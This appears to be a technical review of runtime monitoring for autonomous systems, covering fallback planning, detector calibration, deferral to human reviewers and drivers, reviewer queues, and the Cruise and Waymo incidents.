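For the car in the example, the boundary of that set is 16.1 metres from the obstacle, but a monitor that switches only at that distance will switch too late. If the monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car may travel another 1.4 metres before the next check. If the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, it travels another 2.8 metres. The monitor therefore has to switch when the obstacle is still 20.2 metres away. The obstacle in the example appeared at 20 metres, which is slightly too close for this car.

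This rule requires the distance to the obstacle, which the monitor may not have after a perception failure. A separate laser could measure the distance, but Ferreira and colleagues point out that simple sensors can't distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. An emergency braking system should stop for a pedestrian but may only need to slow slightly for a vehicle. If it can't distinguish them, the system has to stop for every obstacle, which makes the car much less available.

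Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, handle the loss of perception by defining recovery sets, which are sets of states where the robot can stay safe indefinitely without the perception system that may have failed. A drone that has landed in an empty field is in such a set, because it does not need to see obstacles to stay on the ground. But if the drone is above a busy road when its camera fails, dropping straight down creates a new hazard.

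### Planning that keeps a fallback available

Their planner makes sure that the robot can always reach a recovery set. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. At each step:

1. The planner computes one plan for the mission and another that leads to a recovery set within a fixed number of steps. The fallback plan may use only the measurements that remain reliable when perception fails.
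2. Both plans have to begin with the same action, and the robot carries out that action.
3. If there is no alarm, the planner computes two new plans. If there is an alarm, the robot follows the rest of the previous fallback plan, which the planner computed while the position estimate was still reliable.

The fallback plan must work for every position within a specified error bound and for every disturbance, such as a gust of wind, up to a specified strength. A larger error bound makes the robot more cautious in normal operation, while a smaller one makes it stop relying on perception sooner.

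The safety proof depends on the alarm coming no later than the first step at which the perception error exceeds the bound. One step later, the planner could be basing its fallback on a wrong position. The researchers therefore calibrate the detector with conformal prediction, using runs in which they know the true error. If n of those runs contain a perception fault, the chance of missing the first fault in a new run is at most:

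δ + 1/(n + 1)

The developer chooses δ. For a total limit of 5%, n has to be at least 20, because with fewer faults the monitor can only meet the limit by raising an alarm at every step. The guarantee holds for any detector, but a poor one will raise many needless alarms. The guarantee weakens if the new runs differ from the calibration runs. The method therefore protects against inputs that were missing from the perception model's training data, as long as similar inputs appeared during calibration. Its guarantee is much weaker for situations that nobody has recorded.

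The researchers first simulated a drone with a perfect monitor. In one example, the drone's vision failed while it was landing. With a fallback plan, it broke off the landing and flew up into open space, while a drone whose planner assumed perception would always work crashed. In another example, the drone had to cross a road on which it was not allowed to land. It slowed down on the near side and crossed only when the planner had found a fallback route to the far side. When the planner looked for a fallback only after the fault, the drone had nowhere to land but the road. These are single examples and don't measure success rates, but they show that this approach makes the drone give up some speed even when there is no alarm.

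A larger test used a real detector and X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway while a neural network estimated its position and heading from camera images. The researchers trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, then tested it in rain, snow and darkness. In 20 example runs without a fallback, rain started after 20 seconds and every aircraft ran off the runway.

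The detector was an autoencoder, which raised an alarm when it reconstructed an image badly. The fallback was to brake to a standstill. The researchers calibrated the detector on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. With the limit on missed faults set at 10%, no aircraft went more than 6 metres from the centreline, the distance at which it would have left the runway. They calculated that more than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have left the runway without the fallback.

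This is unusually direct evidence that a detector and a fallback can prevent harm together, but up to a fifth of the alarms were needless. The study's false positive rate was close to zero at limits as low as 5%. That rate counts only alarms in runs where the perception error never exceeded the bound, so it excludes needless alarms that stopped an aircraft after a real perception fault when it would have stayed on the runway anyway.

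The simulation leaves out any harm from stopping, so it gives no estimate of q, the chance that a needless alarm leads to harm. An aircraft standing on a runway could be in the way of another, especially in heavy rain or snow. The system also can't resume taxiing after an alarm, which makes every needless stop highly disruptive.

### Waiting for a slow decision

If braking is the only fallback, the system doesn't have to choose one, but a drone may have several places to land, and the best one can depend on what caused the alarm. A large language model could choose the landing site, but it takes time to respond.

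Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, describe AESOP, a system that handles anomalies during a drone's flight in two stages. A fast detector compares a description of the scene with descriptions from earlier flights and raises an alarm if it finds nothing similar. The alarm starts a slower language model, which decides whether the drone should carry on or go to one of its recovery regions.

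The planner has to keep every recovery region reachable while the language model is working. It computes a route to each region and makes all the routes share the same actions for the longest time the model might take, after which they branch. In practice, the drone slows down during the shared part, because otherwise it would fly past the last point where it could turn towards one of the regions.

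The researchers compared three planners in 500 simulated delivery scenarios. They counted a recovery as successful if the drone reached the region the language model had chosen.

| Planner | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|
| Looks for a route only after it detects danger | 15% |
| Keeps a fallback available but ignores the model's response time | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The middle row shows the 2023 planner. It worked well for the taxiing aircraft, where the only fallback was to brake, but it was not designed to keep several routes open during a long wait. With the same alarm and recovery regions, s can therefore vary widely depending on how the system flies before and during the switch.

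The 100% depends on two conditions, one of which is that the language model answers in time. The simulation allowed 1.5 seconds, a figure the researchers took from earlier work on GPT-4. But on their own drone computer, they measured a mean of 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds for GPT-4 when the models reasoned step by step. A newer model may be faster, but a developer still has to measure how long the slowest likely answer takes with the chosen model and network connection, and give the planner at least that much time. Sinha and colleagues don't specify what the drone should do if the answer still doesn't arrive.

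The language model must also choose correctly. In a separate test on written descriptions of air-taxi flights, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous situations and in 10% of the harmless but unusual ones. Even if every fallback had succeeded, s could not have exceeded 0.89. When GPT-4 answered immediately, the figures were 65% and 6%, so skipping the reasoning saves time but misses about three times as many dangers.

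The second stage also makes needless alarms less disruptive. In a demonstration with a real drone, an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground set off the fast detector. The language model classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed at its original destination. A system that always diverted after an alarm would have abandoned the landing. The real flights show that the system can run on a drone, but they covered too few scenarios to provide a reliable success rate.

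### Preparing the fallback in advance

Another way to save time is to do the slow work before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FORTRESS that does this. While a drone is flying normally, a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, looks for possible landing places, such as empty flat roofs. Another model lists dangers the drone might meet, such as high temperatures or people nearby. The system stores both, and after an alarm it checks which nearby areas resemble a listed danger and plans a path around them to a stored landing place.

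The table gives the mean times that both studies measured on their drone computers. The last column shows how far a drone would travel in each time if it didn't slow down from 2.5 metres per second, the average speed of a simulated AESOP flight.

| Task | When it happens | Mean time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AESOP: recognise objects and compare the scene with earlier ones | Before the alarm | 0.05 s | 0.1 m |
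| AESOP: decide with GPT-3.5 Turbo | After the alarm | 3.1 s | 8 m |
| AESOP: decide with GPT-4 | After the alarm | 18.9 s | 47 m |
| FORTRESS: find landing places | In advance | 5.8 s | 15 m |
| FORTRESS: list dangers | In advance | 3.7 to 15.7 s | 9 to 39 m |
| FORTRESS: check areas for danger | After the alarm | 0.01 s | less than 0.1 m |
| FORTRESS: plan a safe path | After the alarm | 1.3 s | 3 m |

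FORTRESS also needs 4 to 5 seconds in advance to set its danger thresholds. Even with the fastest options, it does more than 13 seconds of work before the alarm and about 1.3 seconds after it. That may be fast enough for a slow drone with open air around it, but the car in the braking example would travel 18 metres in that time. The planning time also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.55 seconds, so a safety margin based on the mean would often be too small.

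A stored landing place can become unsafe before the drone needs it, for example if people have moved onto a roof that was empty. The check after the alarm can catch this if the drone detects the people and the system classifies them as a danger. Ganai and colleagues tested this kind of classification with data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, where a ladder was safe but a person standing on one was not. Their best version identified 82% of the unsafe descriptions and accepted 98% of the safe ones. Two other versions, which differed only in the model that turned the descriptions into numbers, identified 51% and 59% of the unsafe ones, although one of these had identified 97% on an artificial dataset about boats.

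Asking a reasoning model directly gave a different balance of errors, with OpenAI's o4-mini identifying every unsafe description from the construction room but rejecting 30% of the safe ones. A fallback planner that overlooks a danger may fly the drone into it, and one that rejects too many good places may have nowhere left to land, as happened in the parachute study.

In simulated flights over a city, FORTRESS produced successful and safe landing plans more often than a planner based on AESOP, which didn't avoid dangerous areas on its way to the landing place. It also did better than a planner that simply steered around whatever a vision-language model identified as unsafe. All three used the same method of finding landing places, so the comparison is mainly of their routes. The researchers assumed that a monitor would raise the alarm and did not test one, so their results are evidence about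 s, the success of the response, but not about d, the chance of an alarm in a hazardous run. FORTRESS treats dangerous areas as fixed, so it doesn't yet plan around a moving vehicle or a spreading fire.

### A fallback that injured someone

A fallback can start promptly, work as designed and still be the wrong action. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. It moved about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order suspending Cruise's permits that month.

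In a recall report filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration in November 2023, Cruise said the cause was its collision detection software, which had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software therefore ordered the car to pull out of traffic when the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software.

Pulling over is a reasonable response to many minor collisions, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. It was dangerous here because the software had misjudged the collision. A test that checked only whether the taxi noticed a collision and reached the side of the road could have counted this response as a success.

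The harm formula doesn't capture the case well either. The collision was real, so the alarm was not needless and the additional injury doesn't belong under q. The first term counts the run as one harm whether the taxi stays still or drags the pedestrian. To capture the difference, an evaluator has to record each harm's severity and compare it with what would have happened without the fallback.

The trigger was a collision, not an OOD detector. The case is evidence that a mitigation can cause harm, but not of how often a fallback would do so after an OOD alarm.

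## Handing flagged inputs to people

When the mitigation is handing the input to a person, s depends on whether someone is available, how quickly they respond and how often they are right. Many evaluations measure none of these and instead use a fixed penalty for each rejected input to represent whatever happens next.

### A fixed price for each rejection

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace this approach to a 1970 paper by Chow on the tradeoff between errors and rejections. Chow's rule compares two costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and a rejection costs c. If r(x) is the chance that the model is wrong on input x, accepting its answer has an expected cost of r(x), while rejecting it costs c. The system should therefore reject the input when:

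r(x) > c

Over a whole test set, the average cost per input is:

Cost = share of inputs accepted and wrong + c × share of inputs rejected

In the invented example below, a detector sorts 1,000 images into five groups by score.

| Detector's score | Images | Model errors | Model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| Low | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Middle | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| High | 100 | 40 | 40% |
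| Very high | 50 | 30 | 60% |

If c is 0.1, ten rejections count as much as one error, and Chow's rule rejects the top three groups, or 300 images. The 700 accepted images contain 15 errors, and the rejections count as another 30, for a total of 45. Rejecting only the top two groups would bring the total to 60, and rejecting the top four would bring it to 55.

Applying the rule requires the error rate r(x) at each score. A detector's scores rank inputs but usually aren't probabilities, so an evaluator has to estimate r(x) from labelled data. The estimate can become wrong when conditions change, which is when the detector matters most.

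### Risk at different acceptance rates

Researchers who don't know the price often plot the model's risk against its acceptance rate, the share of inputs it handles itself. They usually measure selective risk:

Selective risk = wrong answers accepted / inputs accepted

In the example, selective risk is 11.5% if the system accepts every image, 5.3% if it accepts 85% of them and 2.1% if it accepts 70%. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives a more general form in which the loss from an accepted answer can depend on the error, so an evaluator can count a missed pedestrian as worse than an extra box.

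The area under this curve (AURC) summarises it in one number. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021), AURC estimates the expected selective risk if someone picks the acceptance rate at random.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that AURC gives too much weight to errors the model makes with high confidence. They propose dividing by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones:

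Generalized risk = wrong answers accepted / all inputs

The area under this second curve, AUGRC, is the average risk of accepting an error. The two areas can rank detectors differently. Suppose a model makes two errors on ten inputs, and two detectors rank the inputs from most to least trustworthy. The table shows each risk averaged over the ten possible acceptance rates.

| | Ranks of the two errors | AURC | AUGRC |
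|---|---|---|---|
| Detector C | 1st and 10th | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Detector D | 4th and 5th | 0.19 | 0.13 |

Across the ten acceptance rates, detector C lets an error through 11 times and detector D 13 times. But when the system accepts only one input, C's selective risk is 100%, and this value accounts for a third of its AURC. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six datasets, and switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of them.

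AUGRC is better for comparing methods. For a system in use, which runs at one threshold, Traub and colleagues still recommend selective risk, because it gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. Rejected inputs add nothing to selective risk or to the generalized risk that AUGRC averages, so both measures assume that every rejected input is then handled perfectly.

### Selective classification with OOD inputs

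If some inputs are OOD, the model's error rate on familiar data isn't enough to decide which inputs to reject. Let u be the chance that an input is OOD, r the chance that the model is wrong if the input is familiar, and w the cost of accepting an OOD input. By the same comparison of costs, the system should reject the input when:

(1 − u) × r + u × w > c

Suppose r is 0.04, u is 0.08 and c is 0.1. If every OOD input belongs to a new class, any answer to an OOD input is wrong, so w is 1. The left-hand side is then 0.037 + 0.08, or about 0.117, so the system should reject the input. A system that compared only r or only u with c would accept it.

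*SCOD* (2024) proves that the best strategy takes this general form, using a linear rule, possibly with some randomness, based on the classifier's expected error on familiar data and on how likely the input is under the familiar distribution relative to the OOD one. It also proves that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can reliably learn this strategy from familiar data alone. It proposes adding an unlabelled mixture of familiar and OOD data, which a developer might collect by recording the inputs the system receives in use. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) likewise warns that reusing existing methods for either task may not be enough.

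These rules still assign the same penalty to every rejection. If a car hands an image to a remote operator, the operator will probably recognise a dog at once, although the model has no label for it. In thick fog, the operator may be no better than the model at identifying what is in the image. Rejecting the dog image is therefore much more likely to prevent harm.

### A person's errors in place of the price

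The price c covers everything that a rejection leads to, including the reviewer's time, the delay and the reviewer's own mistakes. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, point out that work on selective prediction ignores how accurate the human expert is after the model abstains. An evaluation that measures this accuracy can replace the price with actual errors:

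Total error = acceptance rate × model's error rate on accepted inputs + (1 − acceptance rate) × person's error rate on flagged inputs

The last term must use the person's error rate on the flagged inputs, which are often hard for people too. Suppose a reviewer in the example gets 10% of all 1,000 images wrong, with error rates of 2%, 8%, 22%, 25% and 32% in the five groups, from very low to very high scores. Using 0.1 for the last term would understate the reviewer's error rate on the flagged images, because those have the higher scores.

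| Groups the person reviews | Images reviewed | Errors expected at a flat 10% | Errors at the measured rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 115 | 115 |
| Very high | 50 | 90 | 101 |
| High and above | 150 | 60 | 86 |
| Middle and above | 300 | 45 | 89 |
| Low and above | 500 | 55 | 95 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

Calculated with the flat rate, the best choice is to hand over 300 images, with 45 predicted errors, but the actual number is 89. With the measured rates, the best choice is to hand over 150 images, which leaves 86 errors and halves the reviewer's work. The middle group should stay with the model because its error rate on those images, though high at 20%, is lower than the reviewer's 22%.

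The improved rule is to hand over an input when the model's chance of error exceeds the person's by enough to justify the person's time. This requires estimating both error rates for each kind of input. Evaluators often take the person's error rate from old records of people who worked without knowing about any model. Several experiments have tested whether people make the same decisions once a model hands them inputs.

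### How a deferral message changes people's answers

Bondi and colleagues tested a system for deciding whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers had matched the consensus label 96.1% of the time, compared with 97.2% for the model. Choosing perfectly between the two on each image would have given 99.4%. Their system deferred to a person when the model's score was in an uncertain middle range, which covered about 1% of images. They estimated that this would take at most about 3 hours of human work a month, compared with 302 hours for reviewing every image.

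They then recruited 198 people online and showed each of them 80 of the deferred images, 20 with each of four messages. The model was right on half of the 80 images. The last two accuracies in the table are calculated from the averages in the paper.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No information about the model | 58.4% |
| That the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
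| Both | about 59% |

People did better when told that the model had deferred, perhaps because they expected a difficult image and concentrated harder. The researchers didn't test this explanation. Showing the prediction reduced accuracy, mainly on images that the model got wrong. On those images, participants who saw only the prediction were right 41.9% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing and the average of 50.6% under the other messages.

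The images that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Participants who didn't see a prediction were right on 66.3% of the images the model got right and 50.5% of those it got wrong. The model was right on 57.7% of the full set of deferred images. Weighting the participants' results to match that share puts their accuracy at about 60%, so handing these images to them would have improved accuracy by only about two percentage points. That is much less than the volunteers' 96.1% accuracy on ordinary images suggests. The participants had only brief training, which may explain part of the gap.

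Bondi and colleagues don't expect the effects of particular messages to carry over to other tasks. A medical experiment supports their caution. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to treat patients in written cases. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that each need a different treatment. Each clinician treated three patients without AI. For six more, a random half of the clinicians saw all the model's predictions, while the other half saw the message "the model defers to you" whenever the system withheld one.

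The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The system hid every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, with the correct ones making up about 11% of all hidden predictions. This is close to testing a perfect detector. The table covers the decisions for which the system flagged a prediction as potentially harmful.

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
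|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

When the system withheld a prediction, clinicians recovered only 5 of the 12 percentage points of accuracy they had lost, whereas a simulation based on old records would assume that they return to 62%. The remaining gap in overall accuracy wasn't statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Withholding predictions eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. For these patients, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

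When the model gave no output about a disease, clinicians may have assumed the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing output didn't mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2 among those who had. Training might therefore help, but the clinicians with experience of such tools also differed in age and profession, and the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two increases was statistically significant. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, so tiredness could also explain part of the gap between those cases and the later ones.

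In the worked example, if a deferral message increased the reviewer's error rate by 7 percentage points on the 150 flagged images, total errors would rise from 86 to about 97. This would remove more than a third of the benefit of having a reviewer, even with the same detector.

### Learning when a clinician does better

Dvijotham and colleagues developed CoDoC, a system that decides whether to use a diagnostic model's answer or ask a clinician. It uses past cases, each with the model's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis, to estimate how often the model and the clinician are right at each score. It then defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician is right more often. This is the rule from the worked example, with smoothing to make it reliable when there are few cases.

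The largest test used breast-screening records from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had cancer. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. Deferring to this process only when CoDoC predicted it to be more reliable would have cut the average number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. It would also have reduced the number of women called back for further tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000, with the same rate of cancer detection.

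In a study of tuberculosis screening in Bangladesh, CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of five commercial products that read chest X-rays. For the other two, the researchers looked for the best possible deferral rule by fitting it directly to the test data, with up to ten separate ranges of scores to defer. Even this hardly improved on the model alone, so using the confidence score to decide when to ask a radiologist had almost no benefit.

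Average accuracy alone would not have predicted which products would benefit from deferring uncertain cases to radiologists. Manufacturer 1's product was better overall than the radiologists at both recognising tuberculosis and ruling it out. Deferring its uncertain cases still raised the share of healthy people correctly identified as not having tuberculosis from 65.6% to 68.3%, because the radiologists did better on some of those cases.

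The researchers also applied a mammography model to patients from a US screening centre that was not in its training data, and its accuracy fell. After they adjusted CoDoC with 8,783 local cases, it detected 6.9 percentage points more of the cancers than a single human reader did, without a meaningful increase in false alarms, and needed 55% fewer readings. This is encouraging for gradual changes, such as a move to a new hospital, where developers can collect labelled cases first. They would have no such cases for a sudden change, such as a car's first encounter with a flood.

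All of these results rely on clinicians' past decisions. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023), a note published with the study, describes the research as "purely theoretical". Unlike a fixed penalty for deferral, the study measures people's accuracy on the right inputs, but it assumes that they would make the same decisions after a deferral. The results from Jabbour and colleagues make that doubtful. Clinicians who received only the difficult cases would also see a different mix of patients, and might become more or less willing to call them back.

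### Drivers who have to take over

A clinician can usually spend another minute on an X-ray, but a driver may have only seconds. Takeover experiments, usually run in a simulator, measure what happens when an automated car asks the driver to take control. When the mitigation is a handover to the driver, the switching time in its time budget includes the time needed to notice the request, look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel.

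Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, and its system alerts the driver as soon as it detects an obstacle 300 metres ahead. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 75 metres to stop, so the driver must start braking within the first 225 metres, which take 7.5 seconds to cover. If half of all drivers take 4 seconds to respond and the other half take 8, half of them hit the obstacle and s is 0.5, even though the average response time of 6 seconds is within the limit.

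An experiment therefore has to report how many drivers respond within the available time, which the average response time alone can't show. It should also record what they do next, since a driver who responds within a second may still swerve into another car. The results may not apply to everyday driving, because people who know they are in a takeover experiment may watch the road more closely than someone who hasn't had a request for months.

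The experiment should also include needless takeover requests, because drivers may learn to ignore them and a sudden takeover on an empty road could cause a crash. An experiment in which every request comes before a real obstacle can't measure either effect.

### Agents that ask a simulated expert

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers simulate the expert. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents YRC-Bench, a benchmark for agents that can hand control to an expert at any step and take it back later. It covers 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The agent first learns one set of tasks without help, then faces different ones, such as larger mazes or blocks in new colours, with an expert available.

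The benchmark charges a fixed price for each step under the expert's control:

Score for a step = reward − α × expert's average reward per step

Points are subtracted only for steps when the expert is in control. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step. With α = 0.5, the agent loses half that rate, 0.1 points, for each step of help, so 20 steps of help subtract 2 points. With α = 1, an agent that always asks for help earns about zero. Because the real penalty for asking for help is unknown, the researchers test several values of α between 0 and 1 and summarize the results as the area under a curve.

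The experts are very good. In the mazes and games, the researchers trained them on the test tasks until they stopped improving. For the robot arm, the expert is a program written specifically for the task. All of the experts are always available, respond immediately and don't get tired. Unlike the people in the Serengeti experiment, they don't find an input harder just because the agent does. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may not reflect the variability and biases of human operators, and that asking for help can be a greater burden in some situations than in others.

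Even with such good experts, deciding when to ask them was difficult. The researchers compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a rate chosen in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. They also tested an OOD detector, Deep SVDD, which flags inputs that lie far from the training data in a learned representation. Methods based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed it in 10 of the 19 environments.

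For comparison, the researchers trained a policy with access to the expert and the test tasks. It did substantially better than the practical methods in 10 environments, so better timing could have made the same expert more useful. The benchmark provides good evidence about when an agent should ask for help, but little evidence about s for a human expert, because the researchers built the expert's competence into the test.

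### When too many alarms arrive at once

The studies so far give each reviewer one input at a time, but a change in conditions can affect a whole fleet at once. Suppose a team of reviewers can clear 120 alarms an hour and normally receives 60. Fog then raises the number to 300. The backlog grows by the difference:

Alarms waiting = (alarms per hour − reviews per hour) × hours

Wait for the newest alarm = alarms waiting / reviews per hour

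After one hour, 180 alarms are waiting, and the newest will wait 90 minutes. If the fog then clears and alarms return to 60 an hour, the team needs another three hours to clear the backlog.

Waits become too long for urgent decisions much sooner. If the team handles alarms in order, the wait reaches one minute after 40 seconds of fog, when only about three alarms have arrived. Almost all of the 300 alarms in that hour would therefore wait longer than a minute. Even if the reviewers were as accurate as before, s would be close to zero for any hazard that needs an answer within a minute.

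Queues also form when a team has enough capacity on average, because alarms don't arrive evenly. In the simplest queueing model, which treats the team as one fast reviewer with random arrivals and review times, the average wait is 30 seconds at 60 alarms an hour. At 110 alarms an hour, still below the limit of 120, the average wait is 5.5 minutes, because a team that is busy nearly all the time has little spare capacity to handle a surge.

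The best threshold therefore depends on how many images the reviewers have time for. If they can review only 50 of the 1,000 images in the example, they should take the group with very high scores, where each review prevents an average of 0.28 errors, compared with 0.15 in the high group. Reviewing the middle group adds errors and takes time away from images where review helps.

A developer can prepare for a surge by hiring more reviewers, putting urgent alarms first, or raising the threshold when the queue grows. One decision can also cover many alarms if they share a cause. Each option needs testing with alarms that arrive together, because independent alarms will produce a much shorter queue than fog would. The system also needs something safe to do while it waits, such as an automatic stop, though for a car in traffic, waiting can cause harm.

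### The San Francisco power cut

One such surge occurred on December 20, 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and stalled Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo describes the event in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a backlog of requests delayed some responses, which added to the congestion.

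Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) describes human "fleet response" agents who help when a car requests help with a particular situation. The outage caused many requests at once, so they were far from independent. If only 5% of the 7,000 crossings had led to a request, the agents would have received 350.

Waymo's account supports the basic explanation that the team was overloaded, but it omits the number of requests, the number of agents and the waiting times, so readers can't calculate how badly. It reports 7,000 successful crossings but gives no matching figure for cars that got stuck. It also doesn't report how often an agent's answer changed what a car did, so readers can't tell how many requests were needless.

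The delays also hindered emergency services. According to a summary of a later city hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders, so emergency crews who wanted the cars moved had to wait too.

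In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the event an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars. A test of one car at one dark traffic light could have gone perfectly, because an agent would have been free to answer. Only a test with many cars and a realistic number of agents could have revealed the problem.

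Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. It is now giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. In terms of Chow's rule, this is like raising the penalty for a rejection. The change should shorten the queue, but if some confirmations were preventing mistakes, the cars will now have to avoid those mistakes without human help. Waymo's account includes no measurements of this tradeoff.

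Faster answers might not have been enough once the cars were stuck. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. An agent who handles each car separately may tell one to go before the car blocking it has moved. In such a fleet, the chance s that a response works depends on the order in which agents help the cars, so evaluators can't measure s one request at a time.

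## Experiments with the detector and the mitigation switched on and off

Testing a whole pipeline shows how many harms occur but not what caused them. If half of the hazardous runs still end in harm, the detector may have missed the hazards, the brakes may be too slow, or the alarms may come slightly too late for the brakes to work. A developer can separate these causes by rerunning the same scenarios with an ideal version of the detector or the mitigation.

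### Four arms on the same scenarios

The experiment has four versions, or arms, that differ only in which parts are switched on and whether those parts are real or ideal.

An ideal mitigation prevents the harm whenever an alarm comes before it, takes no time, and causes no damage. In a simulator, for example, the car can stop instantly. An ideal detector raises an alarm in every hazardous run as soon as the hazard appears, and at no other time. Experimenters can build one in a simulator because the unmonitored run shows which scenarios end in harm and when the hazard began.

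The table gives invented results for 100 hazardous scenarios.

| Arm | Detector | Mitigation | Harms | Source of the harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | None | None | 100 | All the scenarios are hazardous by definition |
| Ideal mitigation | Real | Ideal | 20 | Hazards that the detector misses |
| Ideal detector | Ideal | Real | 40 | Hazards that the mitigation can't prevent even after the earliest alarm |
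| Full pipeline | Real | Real | 55 | Both of these, plus alarms that come too late |

A perfect detector would reduce the pipeline's harms from 55 to 40, while a perfect mitigation would reduce them to 20. This developer should probably work on the mitigation first, even though most papers try to improve the detector.

Several studies described earlier cover part of this design. Guerin and colleagues' simulated car stopped instantly, so their pedestrian test combined a real detector with a nearly ideal mitigation. Ganai and colleagues assumed an alarm would come and tested only the drone's response, which is close to the ideal-detector arm. *AutoAgent0* (2026) presents a system for monitoring and correcting a driving model. It evaluates the monitor on 160 routes and compares several recovery methods using the same camera input and basic manoeuvres, so differences in outcomes are easier to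 attribute to the recovery method.

The arms also have to include harmless scenarios. An ideal detector raises no needless alarms and an ideal mitigation does no damage, so harm from needless alarms can appear only in the full pipeline. If the full pipeline raises an alarm in 90 of 900 harmless scenarios and two of those 90 end in harm, then q, the share of needless alarms that end in harm, is about 2%.

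### When the whole does worse than its parts predict

In the example, the detector catches 80% of the hazards and the mitigation can prevent 60% of them. If these two chances were independent, the pipeline would prevent 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the harms and leave 52%, but it leaves 55%.

If the detector and the mitigation tended to fail on the same scenarios, the pipeline would leave fewer harms than independence predicts, not three more, because a hazard that defeats both causes only one harm. The pipeline would leave 40 harms if all 20 missed hazards were among the 40 that the mitigation can't prevent, and 60 if none of them were, provided that no alarm came too late.

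The excess therefore has other possible explanations. The detector may mostly miss hazards that the mitigation could have prevented. Alternatively, some real alarms may come later than the ideal ones, so the mitigation fails in cases where an earlier alarm would have been enough. Both explanations can produce 55 harms:

| What happens in the scenario | Misses fall on preventable hazards | Some alarms come too late |
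|---|---|---|
| The detector misses a preventable hazard | 15 | 12 |
| The detector misses a hazard that was not preventable anyway | 5 | 8 |
| The detector raises an alarm, but the hazard is not preventable | 35 | 32 |
| The detector raises an alarm too late for a preventable hazard | 0 | 3 |
| Total harms | 55 | 55 |

An evaluator can distinguish them by comparing the arms scenario by scenario. If a scenario ends safely in both partly ideal arms but in harm with the full pipeline, the detector raised an alarm and the mitigation could have worked, so a late alarm is the likely cause. Three extra harms could also be due to chance. If the 20 misses fell at random among the 100 scenarios, an excess at least this large would occur about one time in ten.

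Parts of the pipeline can also fail together because they share a cause. For example, heavy rain may hide an obstacle from the detector and lengthen the braking distance. The pipeline then does better than it would if the parts failed independently, but improving the detector helps less, since braking can't prevent a collision in many of the newly detected cases.

### Random alarms and constant mitigation

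A large drop in harm doesn't prove that the detector is useful. For example, two cars collide at a crossing only if they reach the same place at the same moment, so braking at almost any earlier time may prevent the collision by delaying one of them.

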